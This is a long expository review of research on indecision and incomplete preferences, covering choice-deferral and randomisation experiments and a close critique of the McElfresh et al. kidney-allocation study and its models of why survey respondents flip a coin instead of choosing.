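Another experiment asked students to imagine a one-day sale. When the shop offered only a popular Sony CD player for $99, 34% said they would wait and find out more. When it also offered a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, 46% would wait. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa for $105, only 24% would. Adding a serious rival made the decision harder, while adding an inferior option, if anything, made it easier.

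Forty later replications, with 26,703 participants in all, cast doubt on the link between conflict and putting off a choice. Shopping is also an imperfect guide to moral decisions, because a shopper who waits may find a better CD player, while a respondent who asks for a coin toss still has the same two patients to consider.

Waiting makes sense when both options are bad, as when an employer with two weak applicants advertises the job again. *Decide To Defer* (Su, 2023), a conference poster on a small experiment, reports that people put off choosing more often when the options were similar or low in value, and that average value was the strongest predictor. Respondents to a kidney allocation survey can't wait for better candidates, but they may still dislike choosing either of two patients who both seem unlikely to benefit.

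Having two good options can also stop people from choosing either. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia for his children, found two attractive ones in the shop, and went home with neither. Tversky and Shafir found a similar effect in an experiment. They paid 80 students $1.50 each for filling in a questionnaire, then offered half of them a metal pen instead of the money, and 75% took it. The other half could swap the money for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic ones, and only 47% did.

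For this explanation, McElfresh and colleagues cite a different paper, *Choosing to avoid* (1998), by Mary Frances Luce (not the Luce of semiorders). But the paper is about painful trade-offs between important goals, such as how much safety to give up in a car for other benefits. Luce argues that people may avoid confronting such a trade-off by sticking with what they have. A patient choosing between a drug that would prolong her life and one that would spare her pain faces this kind of trade-off even if neither drug is very good. *Attention, Attitudes and Action* (2016) summarises Luce's result as showing that people put off choices more when the options are unpleasant to consider, which is very different from having two attractive options. In its own experiments, fear unrelated to the decision made people more likely to choose.

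Finally, people may have a view but not want to be the one who decides. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that many people follow a rule of thumb, "Do not play God", under which harm done by acting is worse than harm that comes from leaving things alone. *Moral choices* (Gangemi and Mancini, 2013) tested this idea with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone throws a switch that sends it towards one person instead. Participants who chose to do nothing explained that they did not want to interfere with the "natural order". Participants also leaned towards inaction when something in the scenario, such as an authority, reduced the decision-maker's autonomy.

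Both studies were preliminary, and they concerned inaction rather than indecision. Doing nothing in the trolley problem has a definite result, but when two patients need one kidney, there is no natural order to leave alone. *Do not play God* (Mancini and Mancini, 2015) is a little closer to indecision. Participants whose guilt had risen more were more likely to accept a 30:70 split of money, and Mancini and Mancini interpret this as reluctance to decide on behalf of others. The evidence is thin overall, and Waytz and Young (2019) noted that behavioural science had largely ignored the principle of not playing God.

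### Dilemmas and coin tosses

Philosophers have often discussed indecision through moral dilemmas. In *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she refuses. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who later co-wrote *Indecision Modeling*, calls this kind of dilemma symmetrical, because any reason to save one child is equally a reason to save the other. Jean-Paul Sartre described an asymmetrical dilemma, in which a pupil of his had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying home to help his mother. Different values supported each option.

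A dilemma doesn't prove that the options are incomparable. Sophie's options, for example, may be equally bad. Losing something either way is also weak evidence of incomparability, because it can happen even when the comparison is easy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone clearly prefers vanilla ice cream but still feels that it doesn't replace the chocolate.

McElfresh and colleagues say that many philosophers accept a coin toss in symmetrical dilemmas, and name Railton as an exception. The case for a toss is that if no reason favours either child, it overrides no reason and gives each child the same chance.

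Whether Sartre's pupil may toss a coin depends on why he is undecided. If one course is better and he doesn't know which, he should probably try to find out first. If the courses are incomparable, the answer depends on what justifies a choice. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that an option is good enough to choose if no other option is better. Staying and leaving both meet this standard, so the pupil can toss a coin. Under a stricter standard, the chosen option must be at least as good as every other, so he can't justify either. Chang holds that he can justify a choice if the two are on a par, but not if they can't be compared at all.

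McElfresh and colleagues found that survey participants deciding who should receive a kidney often chose to flip a coin between patients who were not equal in value. Some may have wanted a lottery because they thought it was the fairest way to allocate a kidney. That is a definite preference about the procedure, even if it appears in the data as indecision about the patients.

### Telling the explanations apart

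To find out why someone was undecided, a researcher can later ask them a changed version of the question. For each explanation, the table lists a change that should make choosing easier.

| Explanation | What should help |
|---|---|
| Equality | Any improvement to one option |
| Ignorance | More facts, if facts are what the person lacks |
| Unnoticed difference | Two noticeable improvements to the same option |
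| Incomparability or parity | A large improvement to one option |
| Vagueness | A more exact standard for "better" |
| Conflict | Removing the trade-off, or practice in making it |
| Two bad options | Improving both equally |
| Two good options | Making both equally worse |
| Unwillingness to play god | Handing the responsibility to someone else |

Asking the same question again is less informative, because even people who consider two options equal don't choose between them at random. Paul Slovic showed people two gift packages of cash and coupons, with one amount missing, and had them fill in the amount that would make the packages equally attractive. A week later, 88% of them chose the package with more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons. Slovic found the same pattern with college applicants. So if a recruiter couldn't choose between two candidates in March but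 picks the one from her old university every time she is asked in April, she may still consider them equal.

Practice seems to help with conflict between options. Dhar (1997) had some participants practise trading features of the options against money before they chose. Their decisions to put off the choice then depended significantly less on how close the options were in attractiveness. This suggests that some of the indecision arose because people hadn't yet worked out what they wanted.

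When reasons conflict, the wording of the later question can also change the answer. Shafir gave 170 people a custody case in which one parent was average in nearly every way. The other had a good income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Shafir asked half the participants which parent should get custody, and 64% chose the second parent. He asked the other half which parent should not get custody, and 55% named the second parent. If the wording made no difference, that figure would have been 36%.

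Improving both options equally is a good way to test whether someone isn't choosing because both options are bad. Suppose a respondent can't choose between two patients who would each gain two years of life from a kidney transplant, and the researcher changes this to ten years for both. The gap between the patients is the same, so a respondent who was undecided because it was too small should still be undecided. A respondent who thought neither patient would benefit enough may now be willing to choose.

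Someone who refuses to play god may decline to choose between two patients even when one dominates the other, and her response may depend more on her than on the patients. *Is saving lives your task or God's?* compared moral judgements on different days of the week. Inaction appealed more on Sundays to people who believe in a God who intervenes and takes responsibility.

Follow-up questions are unlikely to distinguish incomparability from parity, because in both cases the person can stay undecided even after one option is noticeably improved several times. Choosing may also change what she prefers. Chang argues that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one, which gives her a new reason to stick with it. Suppose the manager finally hires Ana and says a year later that she would hire her again. She may be sincere, but that doesn't show that she preferred Ana when she first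 read the two applications.

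## How common is indecision, and what does forcing a choice do to the data?

Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, to encourage careful answers. This is awkward when a participant says she can't choose, because the experimenter still has to pay her. If a coin toss decides what she gets, she may say she can't choose because she enjoys a gamble. If she can postpone the choice, she may say it only because she hopes to learn more first.

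The share of people who turn out to be undecided varies widely with these rules. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, set their own result beside those of Cohen, Cubitt, Agranov and other economists who had looked for the same thing:

| What an undecided participant could do | Share who did |
|---|---|
| Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | about 10% |
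| Pay a small amount to choose later | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" and have the answer left out | 39% |
| Leave a range of choices to chance | 50–75% |
| Say "not sure", then give a best guess anyway | 87% |

The tasks also differed, so the rules may not explain the whole spread. But the highest figure comes from an experiment in which being unsure did not reduce the payment, which depended only on the best guess.

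### Leaving out the answers people don't stand behind

Nielsen and Rigotti wanted participants to be able to say "I don't know" without a coin toss or a delay. Their 639 online participants compared gambles on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, while another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know.

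The researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from these answers and then pay them whichever of two other gambles it predicted they would prefer. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so participants who invented a preference risked making its prediction worse. Saying "I don't know" also didn't trigger a random draw, so participants who understood the rules had no reason to say it just because they liked randomising. Only 27% clicked to see how the algorithm worked, and they were about seven percentage points more likely than the others to say they didn't know.

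Participants said "I don't know" in only about 3% of comparisons. The 39% who said it at least once did so an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons.

Participants seem to have understood the difference between saying they didn't know and reporting a tie. When the researchers asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart. This pattern is hard to explain if people are undecided only when a difference is too small to notice.

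Participants also said "I don't know" more often when they had good reason to. The researchers gave 200 new participants some gambles with hidden amounts or with payoffs written as complicated formulas. About half said they didn't know how to rank the formula gambles, and 76% of the group said "I don't know" at least once.

Ignorance about the dictionary was not the main cause. Among participants who felt sure how likely a verb was, 36% still said "I don't know" at some point, compared with 43% of those who felt unsure. In a further experiment, 37% said it even though the researchers had announced the exact odds. These participants seem to have lacked a settled view of how much risk to take, and more facts about the gambles would not have given them one.

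Each participant also made the same comparisons with only two answers available. In this forced version, 4.0% of choices broke transitivity, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. When participants could also answer "I don't know", 1.7% of their strict preferences did. Counting contradictions that involve a tie raises the second figure to 3.3%. Part of the gap may be mechanical, because removing the hardest comparisons tends to make the remaining answers look more consistent.

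When participants had freely stated a strict preference for one gamble, they still chose the other 14% of the time in the forced version. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may come from incomplete preferences people don't know they have. If we count everyone who reversed a preference or said "I don't know", 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

The 98% is much weaker evidence than the 39%. A typical participant stated a strict preference in about 45 comparisons between different gambles. Even if everyone had complete preferences and random slips made the two answers differ only 7% of the time, half the observed rate, about 96% of people (1 − 0.93^45) would reverse at least one preference. Slips were probably common, because when one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, participants ranked it higher only 89% of the time.

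The comparisons on which some people most often said "I don't know" were also the ones on which other people most often reversed their choices, with a correlation of about 0.8. So some comparisons are harder than others for nearly everyone. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot tell whether a person who reverses her choice on a hard comparison has no preference or a weak, unstable one.

### Leaving the choice to chance

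In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) let participants leave a choice to a random device, and counted how often they did so to separate the undecided from the indifferent. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn A's contents were known and changed over 21 rows, from 100 red balls to 100 black ones in steps of five. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in a mixture chosen by a colleague who took no other part in the experiment. In each row, participants picked an urn or said they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

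Someone who thinks she has a 42% chance of drawing her colour from urn B will choose urn A whenever it has 45 or more balls of her colour, and urn B whenever urn A has 40 or fewer. If her estimate is exactly 40%, she is indifferent in one row, but no single estimate can make her indifferent in two.

But suppose all she can say is that her chance with urn B is between 30% and 60%, and she prefers an urn only if it is better across that whole range. Then she can't rank the urns when urn A has 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 balls of her colour, so she may use the random device five times.

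About half of the participants used the randomising device more than once. Cettolin and Riedl ran a control experiment that replaced urn B with a certain payment, to check whether participants simply liked randomising or chose carelessly when two options were almost equally good. Hardly anyone in the control used the device more than once, so a general taste for randomising is an unlikely explanation.

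A more specific taste could still explain the randomising. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that people can randomise to protect themselves against unknown odds, and only the main experiment had unknown odds. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), still puts the share consistent with incomplete preferences at about half. In Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, however, it attributes some people's randomising to incomplete preferences and others' to a real preference for randomness.

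In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the reasons people mix between options. Random variation in their choices explained most of the mixing, and incomplete preferences explained only a small part.

### Paying to choose later

A participant who puts off a choice doesn't get a random draw, so she can't be doing it because she likes randomising. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) studied deferral with real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. Students at St Andrews saw 26 menus, each with two to five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. One headset, for instance, was wireless but came from a little-known brand. In the standard treatment, participants had to choose from every menu. In the other, they could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

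At the end, the computer drew one menu for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. One in four participants won the headset they had chosen. In the second of two runs, each winner started with £8. They lost £6 if their final choice contradicted their earlier one, and 50p if they had put off the choice. Someone with a clear favourite would therefore lose money by putting off the choice.

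The choices people made when they could wait were generally more consistent than the forced ones, though this may be partly because they had skipped the hardest menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also gave everyone a questionnaire measuring general indecisiveness. Within the forced group, where everybody answered every menu and so nobody could skip the hardest ones, indecisive people were more likely to contradict themselves. In the group that could wait, people who did so scored higher for indecisiveness than people who didn't. The gap in consistency between the two groups also seemed to shrink during the experiment, perhaps because the forced group gradually worked out what they liked.

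But people have other reasons to wait. In the first run, participants could try the headsets on before their final choice, so the £1 fee for waiting may have seemed a fair price for more information. The second run removed that opportunity, but someone who expected to change her mind could still have saved money by waiting. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify incomplete preferences from waiting alone.

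Postponed choices are harder to interpret when the delay is longer. Danan and Ziegelmeyer, in a 2006 working paper, let people postpone choices between gambles and sure amounts to a later session. Cettolin and Riedl object that postponing reveals indecision only if we assume that having incomplete preferences is linked to wanting to keep one's options open. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes a design without a later session. Participants faced 75 choices between money gambles and could postpone them. If a postponed choice was drawn for payment, they made it at the end of the experiment.

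### Choosing more than one option

Participants in the second headset run could not say that several options were equally good to them. In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, Gerasimou (2021) tried to separate indifference from indecision by letting people choose several things at once. His 282 participants saw 50 menus of pairs of £10 gift cards and could select as many pairs as they liked from each. The computer later drew one menu. Participants who had selected everything on it got one pair at random, while those who had selected only some pairs could pick one of those at the end without charge. One group could also put off the choice at a small cost.

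Gerasimou then asked which of three models came closest to each person's choices. One was an ordinary utility function. In another, the person selects an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise waits. Under this model, selecting several options means she is indifferent between them, and waiting means she is undecided.

In the last model, she selects every option that no other option beats, so indifference and indecision look the same on any one menu. We can tell them apart by comparing menus, much as in the small-improvement argument. Suppose she selects both a bookshop card and a cinema card from one menu, and elsewhere prefers a restaurant card to the bookshop card. If she were indifferent between the bookshop and cinema cards, she should also prefer the restaurant card to the cinema card. If she instead selects both the restaurant and cinema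 cards, she was undecided between the bookshop and cinema cards.

A utility function best fit the choices of 35% of participants, and one of the two models of incomplete preferences best fit those of 21%. The choices of another 10% suggested either a taste for randomising or a habit of accepting anything good enough. The remaining third didn't fit any of these descriptions well. The 21% figure may be too high, because one of those two models includes a utility function as a special case. It always fits a person's choices at least as well as a utility function does, and a few careless selections could make it fit better.

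A taste for randomising is also hard to rule out completely. Someone who can't compare any of the options may select them all and let the computer decide, and a person who enjoys randomness would do the same. Waiting is the clearer sign of indecision in this experiment, but only one group could wait.

In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) found no such role for incomplete preferences. His 214 participants chose which of four paid tasks to do: adding numbers, checking spelling, copying or a memory task. They could select several, and the computer then drew one of their selections. In some rounds they earned a bonus of up to a cent, which grew with the share of the menu they selected. This gave them a reason to select all their favourites rather than just one.

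Bouacida tested whether each person's choices were consistent across menus. For example, someone who selects adding when copying is also available shouldn't select copying and reject adding on another menu. With the small bonus, 40% of participants were consistent. Allowing for incomplete preferences did not explain any more people's choices, and allowing for differences too small to notice explained only marginally more. By contrast, 96% fitted a model in which people have complete preferences but apply them differently from one menu to another. More than half of all selections included several tasks, and indifference remained common even among people who had practised the tasks first.

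Forced choices also did better in this experiment, with 57% of people passing when they had to select exactly one task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because someone who can select several tasks has many more ways to contradict herself. Bouacida's participants also couldn't decline to choose. A person who had no idea how to compare copying with spelling had to select one or both, and an observer might reasonably take "both" for indifference. When Gerasimou let people select several options and also let them wait, their choices were significantly more consistent than forced ones. So letting people not answer may matter more than letting them give several answers.

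### Fifteen questions about a kidney

The first of the two studies in *Indecision Modeling* asked what happens to a moral vote when people may abstain. McElfresh and colleagues showed the same 15 pairs of patients to two groups. One group of 60 had to name a patient each time. The other group, of 62, could instead "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". (An appendix gives the group sizes as 59 and 60, but the vote totals fit 60 and 62.)

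If an analysis allows only two answers, the researcher must decide how to handle the coin flips. Discarding them assumes that the people who flipped would otherwise have voted like everyone else, while counting each flip as half a vote for each patient assumes that they would have chosen at random. McElfresh and colleagues tested both assumptions by checking whether either would reproduce the forced vote. The "majority patient" is the one with more votes in each pair.

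| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Coin allowed, flips discarded | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Coin allowed, flips split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Discarding the 275 flips makes the majority look too large, and splitting them makes it look too small. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Discarding flips also gives less weight to questions on which many people flipped, but this doesn't explain the overestimate, because the majority share is still 83.4% if we weight the forced votes in the same way.

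We can estimate how the people who flipped would have voted. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 83.4% of the second group's 930 answers, or 776, would have gone to the majority patients under forced choice. The second group gave those patients 581 votes directly, so the other 195 would have come from the 275 coin flips. That is about 71% of the flips, compared with 88.7% of the answers that named a patient. On average, the people who preferred a coin toss seem to have leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

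The average hides large differences between questions. In question 10, the forced vote was 54 to 6. When people could flip a coin instead, 35 did, and the rest voted 22 to 5. By the same calculation, about 34 of those 35 people would have named the majority patient if they'd had to choose. In question 1, only about 8 of the 26 flips would have gone to the majority patient. (The paper's table lists 2 flips for this question, but the group size and the totals both imply 26.) These estimates are rough because so few people answered each question.

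For a decision system, question 10 is the more worrying of the two. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to that pair alone would give the majority patient a utility lead of ln(54/6), or about 2.2, based on the forced votes. Most of the people who were allowed to flip a coin did so rather than favour either patient. With their responses, the lead is about 1.5 if we discard the flips and about 0.6 if we split them evenly between the patients.

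McElfresh and colleagues describe a pair of patients who are identical except that one has three drinks and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was allowed. McElfresh and colleagues don't identify the question, but question 10 is the only one in this study on which more than half of the group flipped a coin.

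One of these two patients is at least as good as the other in every respect, so they are comparable. Judging by the forced votes, people probably noticed the difference and agreed on which patient it favoured. They apparently thought it too slight to decide who gets a kidney. The forced answers correctly recorded which patient people preferred, but not their reluctance to act on that preference.

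The practical effect was smaller than these percentages suggest. McElfresh and colleagues introduce the study with an imaginary vote in which X beats Y 10 to 6 under forced choice but loses 7.5 to 8.5 when undecided voters can say so and count as half a vote for each. In the real data, the majority choice was the same in both groups on all 15 questions, so a system that followed the majority on each pair would have made the same decisions with either survey. The size of the majority matters when a model uses it to estimate weights and then applies those weights to patients nobody has compared.

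The statistical test also treats every vote as independent, though each person cast up to 15. Some people are probably harsher on drinkers than others throughout the survey, so each person's votes are correlated. Even a correlation of about 0.1 could push the first result's p-value above the usual 5% threshold. The participants were experienced Mechanical Turk workers with an average age of 35; 68% were men and 82% were white. The two groups contained different people, so no one's forced answer can be compared with their own free answer.

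### From gambles to moral choices

People flipped a coin in 30% of their answers about kidneys, but said "I don't know" in only 3% of Nielsen and Rigotti's comparisons. In the second, larger kidney study, 106 of 132 people flipped at least once, roughly twice the proportion who ever said they didn't know how to rank two gambles. These differences don't necessarily show that moral choices make people much more undecided than money does.

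That may be true, but these figures can't show it, because the two answers mean different things. A participant who says "I don't know" about two gambles is asking the researchers to ignore the question. One who flips a coin for a kidney is choosing a procedure that will give it to somebody, perhaps because she thinks a lottery is fair. Study 1 has no equivalent of Cettolin and Riedl's control experiment, so we don't know how many of the flips came from a preference for lotteries. Participants also lost nothing by flipping, since no money or treatment depended on it.

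Some lessons from gambles probably apply to transplant decisions. Participants were more often undecided when options were complex or very different, and real transplant candidates differ in many more ways than two bets on a dictionary. Extra facts may not help much, since telling participants the exact odds barely reduced their indecision about gambles.

The link between indecision and inconsistency may not hold as well for choices between patients. With headsets and gambles, the forced answers showed some sign of hesitation because people contradicted themselves more often, so a researcher might hope to find the difficult comparisons by looking for noise. But on question 10, 90% of the forced votes favoured one patient, which would have made them look like some of the clearest answers in the survey.

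*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly argues that forced comparisons in moral surveys give a choice made under conflict or indifference the same weight as a decisive judgement. The paper considers letting respondents report conflict and indifference separately. If a group is trying to agree on a rule, reports of indifference show where its members could easily compromise, and reports of conflict show where they find the moral question hard.

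A kidney survey could also combine the coin with Nielsen and Rigotti's method by letting respondents choose a patient, ask for a lottery, or say that they don't want the researchers to learn anything from their answer. The last option would give neither patient a kidney, so people who simply think a lottery is fair would have no reason to choose it.

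## Can the reasons for indecision be modelled?

A third answer shows that someone is undecided, but not why. Follow-up questions could help, but they require a second round with the same people. McElfresh and colleagues instead tried to infer the reason from a single survey. Over 40 questions, someone who flips the coin only when two patients have nearly equal claims will show a different pattern of answers from someone who flips it when both have strong claims. The researchers turned five such patterns into mathematical models and checked which model best predicted each participant's answers.

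### Scoring three responses

In all five models, a person comparing patients A and B gives a score to each possible response: choose A, choose B, or flip the coin. The scores depend on her utility for each patient and on a threshold, written λ (lambda). Chance then adds a random amount to each score, and she gives the response with the highest total. The random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that is popular because it leads to a simple formula. If S stands for a response's score, then

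P(choose A) = e^S(A) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B) + e^S(flip))

and the other two responses work the same way. If we remove the coin and use the patients' utilities as scores, this is the Bradley–Terry model from the worked example. The five models differ only in how they calculate the scores.

### One model for each reason

In Min-δ, where δ (delta) stands for "difference", people flip the coin when the patients are too close in utility:

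choose A: u(A) − u(B)
choose B: u(B) − u(A)
flip: λ

Suppose patient A leads patient B by 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The scores are 1 for choosing A, −1 for choosing B and 0.5 for flipping a coin. Raising e to these powers gives 2.72, 0.37 and 1.65, which add up to 4.74. The person chooses A 57% of the time, chooses B 8% of the time and flips the coin 35% of the time. She would flip it 45% of the time if the patients were equal, and only 8% of the time if A led by 3.

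The random amounts keep the threshold from being a sharp cut-off. McElfresh and colleagues write that someone with a threshold of zero or less is never indecisive, but that is true only without the random amounts. When the patients are equal, a person with a threshold of zero gives all three responses the same score before the random amounts are added, so she flips a coin a third of the time.

Max-δ does the reverse and predicts indecision when the utilities are too far apart. The scores for choosing a patient are the same as before, but the score for flipping is now twice the gap between the utilities, minus λ. If λ is 0.5, the person flips 59% of the time when the gap is 1 and 92% of the time when it is 3. It's hard to see why anyone would behave like this, and McElfresh and colleagues say they included the model for completeness. It seems more natural that people would struggle when two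 patients have very different features, as Nielsen and Rigotti's participants did with gambles whose payoffs were far apart. Max-δ doesn't capture this, because patients can differ in every feature and still have equal utility. McElfresh and colleagues mention that a model could measure the distance between the patients' features instead, but they don't test one.

The next two models depend on how strong the patients' claims are. In Min-U, people flip the coin when neither patient's utility is high enough:

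choose A: u(A)
choose B: u(B)
flip: λ

Economists have long used this formula to model shoppers who can buy one of several products or buy nothing, with λ as the value of buying nothing. Respondents can't choose to give the kidney to nobody, but they may still use the coin flip the way shoppers use the option to buy nothing.

In Max-U, people flip when both patients' utilities are high. The scores for choosing are again u(A) and u(B), and the score for flipping is twice the lower utility, minus λ.

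The Max-U formula doesn't quite match its description. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the patients' utilities are 3 and 1.5. Both are above the threshold, so by the description the person should be undecided. But flipping a coin scores only 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, less than the 3 for choosing the better patient, so without the randomness she chooses that patient. If the weaker patient's utility were 2.5, flipping would score 4 and she would flip. In general, she flips only if the weaker patient's utility minus the gap between the two utilities is still above the threshold. Max-U therefore combines two reasons for indecision, that both patients are good and that their utilities are close.

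The paper's appendix contains a proof that each set of scores matches its description, but for Max-U the proof uses different scores from the main text. Choosing a patient scores that patient's utility minus the other's, and flipping scores the higher of the two utilities minus λ. The proof works with those scores. In the example, choosing the better patient scores 1.5 and flipping scores 2, so the person flips, as the description requires.

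The last model, Dom (for "dominance"), models conflict between features. Each feature contributes separately to a patient's utility, and the score for choosing A is A's smallest lead over B on any feature, which is negative if A is behind on at least one. The score for flipping is a threshold, λ. If λ is positive and there is no randomness, a person chooses only when one patient is ahead by more than λ on every feature.

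This is stricter than ordinary dominance, which allows ties. If two patients are identical except that one has three drinks and the other four, the lighter drinker's smallest lead is zero, so any positive threshold leads to a coin flip. Most people did flip the coin for such a pair, but Min-δ would also predict a coin flip if one drink makes little difference.

To compare the models, take two pairs of patients. The utilities are 2 and 1 in the stronger pair, and −1 and −2 in the weaker pair, so the lead is 1 in both. Suppose the better patient is ahead by 1.5 on age, level on drinking and behind by 0.5 on dependents. With λ set at 0.5, the chance of a coin flip is:

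| Model | Stronger pair | Weaker pair |
|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 35% | 35% |
| Max-δ | 59% | 59% |
| Min-U | 14% | 77% |
| Max-U (main text) | 31% | 2% |
| Dom | 67% | 67% |

If the better patient's lead of 1 were instead spread evenly over the three features, Dom's figure would drop to 44% and the other figures would stay the same.

### Complete preferences, in a loose sense

McElfresh and colleagues call preferences complete because everyone gives exactly one of the three responses. They also assume that each person has a utility function and could use it to rank the patients, but sometimes considers other things and ends up undecided.

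By the stricter definition used here, the same behaviour could count as incomplete. Without the randomness, Min-δ is Luce's semiorder, in which people overlook differences below a fixed threshold. Dom with a threshold of zero leaves a person undecided whenever each patient is ahead on at least one feature, as if she could not weigh one feature against another. Dom is the closest of the five models to incomparability, although the models in the next section, which give a person several utility functions, are closer.

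Several explanations for indecision have no model of their own. Someone who refuses to play god, or who thinks a lottery is fair, may flip the coin for almost any pair. In Min-δ or Min-U, such a person would appear to have a high threshold. A good fit for Min-δ therefore doesn't prove that the person overlooked small differences.

### What undecided people do when they must choose

Most surveys don't offer a coin flip as an answer, so McElfresh and colleagues also modelled forced choice. They assume that a person first draws one of the three responses as before. If she draws a patient, she gives that answer. If she draws the coin flip, she may either draw again from only the two patients, in proportion to their original chances, or pick one of them with equal probability.

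In the earlier Min-δ example, 57% choose the better patient, 8% choose the other and 35% are undecided. If the undecided draw again, they split in the ratio 57 to 8, and the better patient gets 88% of the answers. If they toss a fair coin instead, half of the 35% goes to each patient, and the better one gets 75%.

Another parameter, q, sets the mixture of flipping a fair coin and drawing again. In the paper's text, q is the chance that an undecided person draws again, but in its equation (2), q multiplies the term for the fair coin and 1 − q multiplies the term for drawing again. A flowchart in the version that McElfresh and colleagues presented at a workshop on computational social choice agrees with the text. McElfresh's doctoral dissertation, *Practical Algorithms for Resource Allocation and Decision Making* (2021), repeats the equation unchanged.

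This shouldn't affect how well the models fit, because q can be anything between 0 and 1, and swapping the two cases only turns q into 1 − q. But it reverses the meaning of the estimates. If we follow the text, an estimate of 0.1 means that undecided people nearly always toss a fair coin, but if we follow the equation, it means that they nearly always draw again.

The smaller kidney study allows a rough check of this account of forced choice. Discarding the coin flips is much like assuming that undecided people draw again, and splitting the flips evenly is the same as assuming that they flip a fair coin. The real forced vote fell roughly midway between the results of these two methods, which is about what we'd expect if slightly over half of the undecided people drew again.

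The model fits single questions less well. On question 10, any mixture of the two should give the majority patient between 64% and 81% of the forced vote, but the actual figure was 90%. On question 1, the range is 71% to 86%, and the actual figure was 63%. This uses the corrected count of 26 flips. With only about 60 people in each group, chance could explain either miss. The model could also produce a figure like 90% if the people who flip most often are the most one-sided when they do choose.

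### Which model predicted each person best?

The second study in *Indecision Modeling* had enough answers from each participant to fit the models to each person separately. McElfresh and colleagues recruited 150 people who had the option to flip a coin and 153 who didn't. They hid three or four attention checks among the questions, each with a choice between giving a kidney to a patient who was already dead and giving it to a 30-year-old light drinker with two dependents. They excluded anyone who chose the dead patient, which left 132 people in each group. Both groups answered the same 132 sequences of 40 comparisons. The researchers also removed the 26 people in the coin group who never flipped, since their answers showed no indecision to model.

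The researchers divided each person's answers at random into 20 for fitting and 20 for testing. Fitting meant finding a weight for each of the three features, a threshold and, in the forced group, q. They tried many sets of values, scattered evenly over the possible range, and kept the set that made the 20 fitting answers most probable. They tried 1,000 sets per model for people who could flip the coin and 5,000 for the others. With four or five numbers to find, this is only about as thorough as trying five or six values of each.

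They compared the five models with three other methods. One was ordinary logit, a Bradley–Terry model in which features determine utility. Another assumed that people flip the coin at a fixed rate and otherwise choose a patient at random. The last was a neural network with layers of 32 and 16 nodes and no built-in theory of indecision.

The table shows how many people each method predicted best, and the median test log-likelihood per answer.

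| Method | Best, coin allowed | Test score | Best, forced choice | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 29 (27%) | −0.85 | 26 (20%) | −0.47 |
| Max-δ | 11 (10%) | −0.90 | 31 (23%) | −0.47 |
| Min-U | 8 (8%) | −0.88 | 1 (1%) | −0.56 |
| Max-U | 22 (21%) | −0.83 | 1 (1%) | −0.55 |
| Dom | 0 (0%) | −0.95 | 2 (2%) | −0.58 |
| Ordinary logit | 5 (5%) | −0.90 | 4 (3%) | −0.55 |
| Random answers | 1 (1%) | −1.10 | 6 (5%) | −0.69 |
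| Neural network | 30 (28%) | −1.15 | 61 (46%) | −0.49 |

The scores are easier to read as probabilities. A score of −0.85 means that the model gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 43% on average (using a geometric average), compared with 33% for guessing among three responses. With two responses, a score of −0.47 corresponds to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that different models suit different people. The best-scoring model does vary from person to person, but it would vary even if everyone were undecided for the same reason, because 20 test answers are too few to identify a person's best model reliably. The median scores of Min-δ and Max-U differ by 0.02 per answer, or 0.4 over 20 answers. For a person with a gap of that size, the 20 answers are only about 1.5 times as probable under one model as under the other. If all eight methods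 were equally good, each would come first by chance for about 13 of the 106 people who flipped at least once. Min-δ and Max-U came first more often than that, but Max-δ did not.

According to the paper's text, the researchers ranked the methods by their scores on the answers each model was fitted to, but according to the table's caption, they used the test answers. They must have used the test answers. On the fitted answers, the neural network had a median score of −0.04, compared with −0.81 for the best of the other methods, so ranking by those scores would have put it first for almost everyone.

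The network's results on new answers were much more erratic. With the coin allowed, it was the best method for more people than any other, yet its median test score was worse than that of random answers. It has 512 connections between its two inner layers alone, far more than 20 answers can determine. McElfresh and colleagues attribute its failures to overfitting, meaning that it learned the quirks of those answers along with the pattern. An overfitted network tends to make very confident predictions, so it scores extremely well on people whose answers happen to follow the pattern it learned and terribly on the rest.

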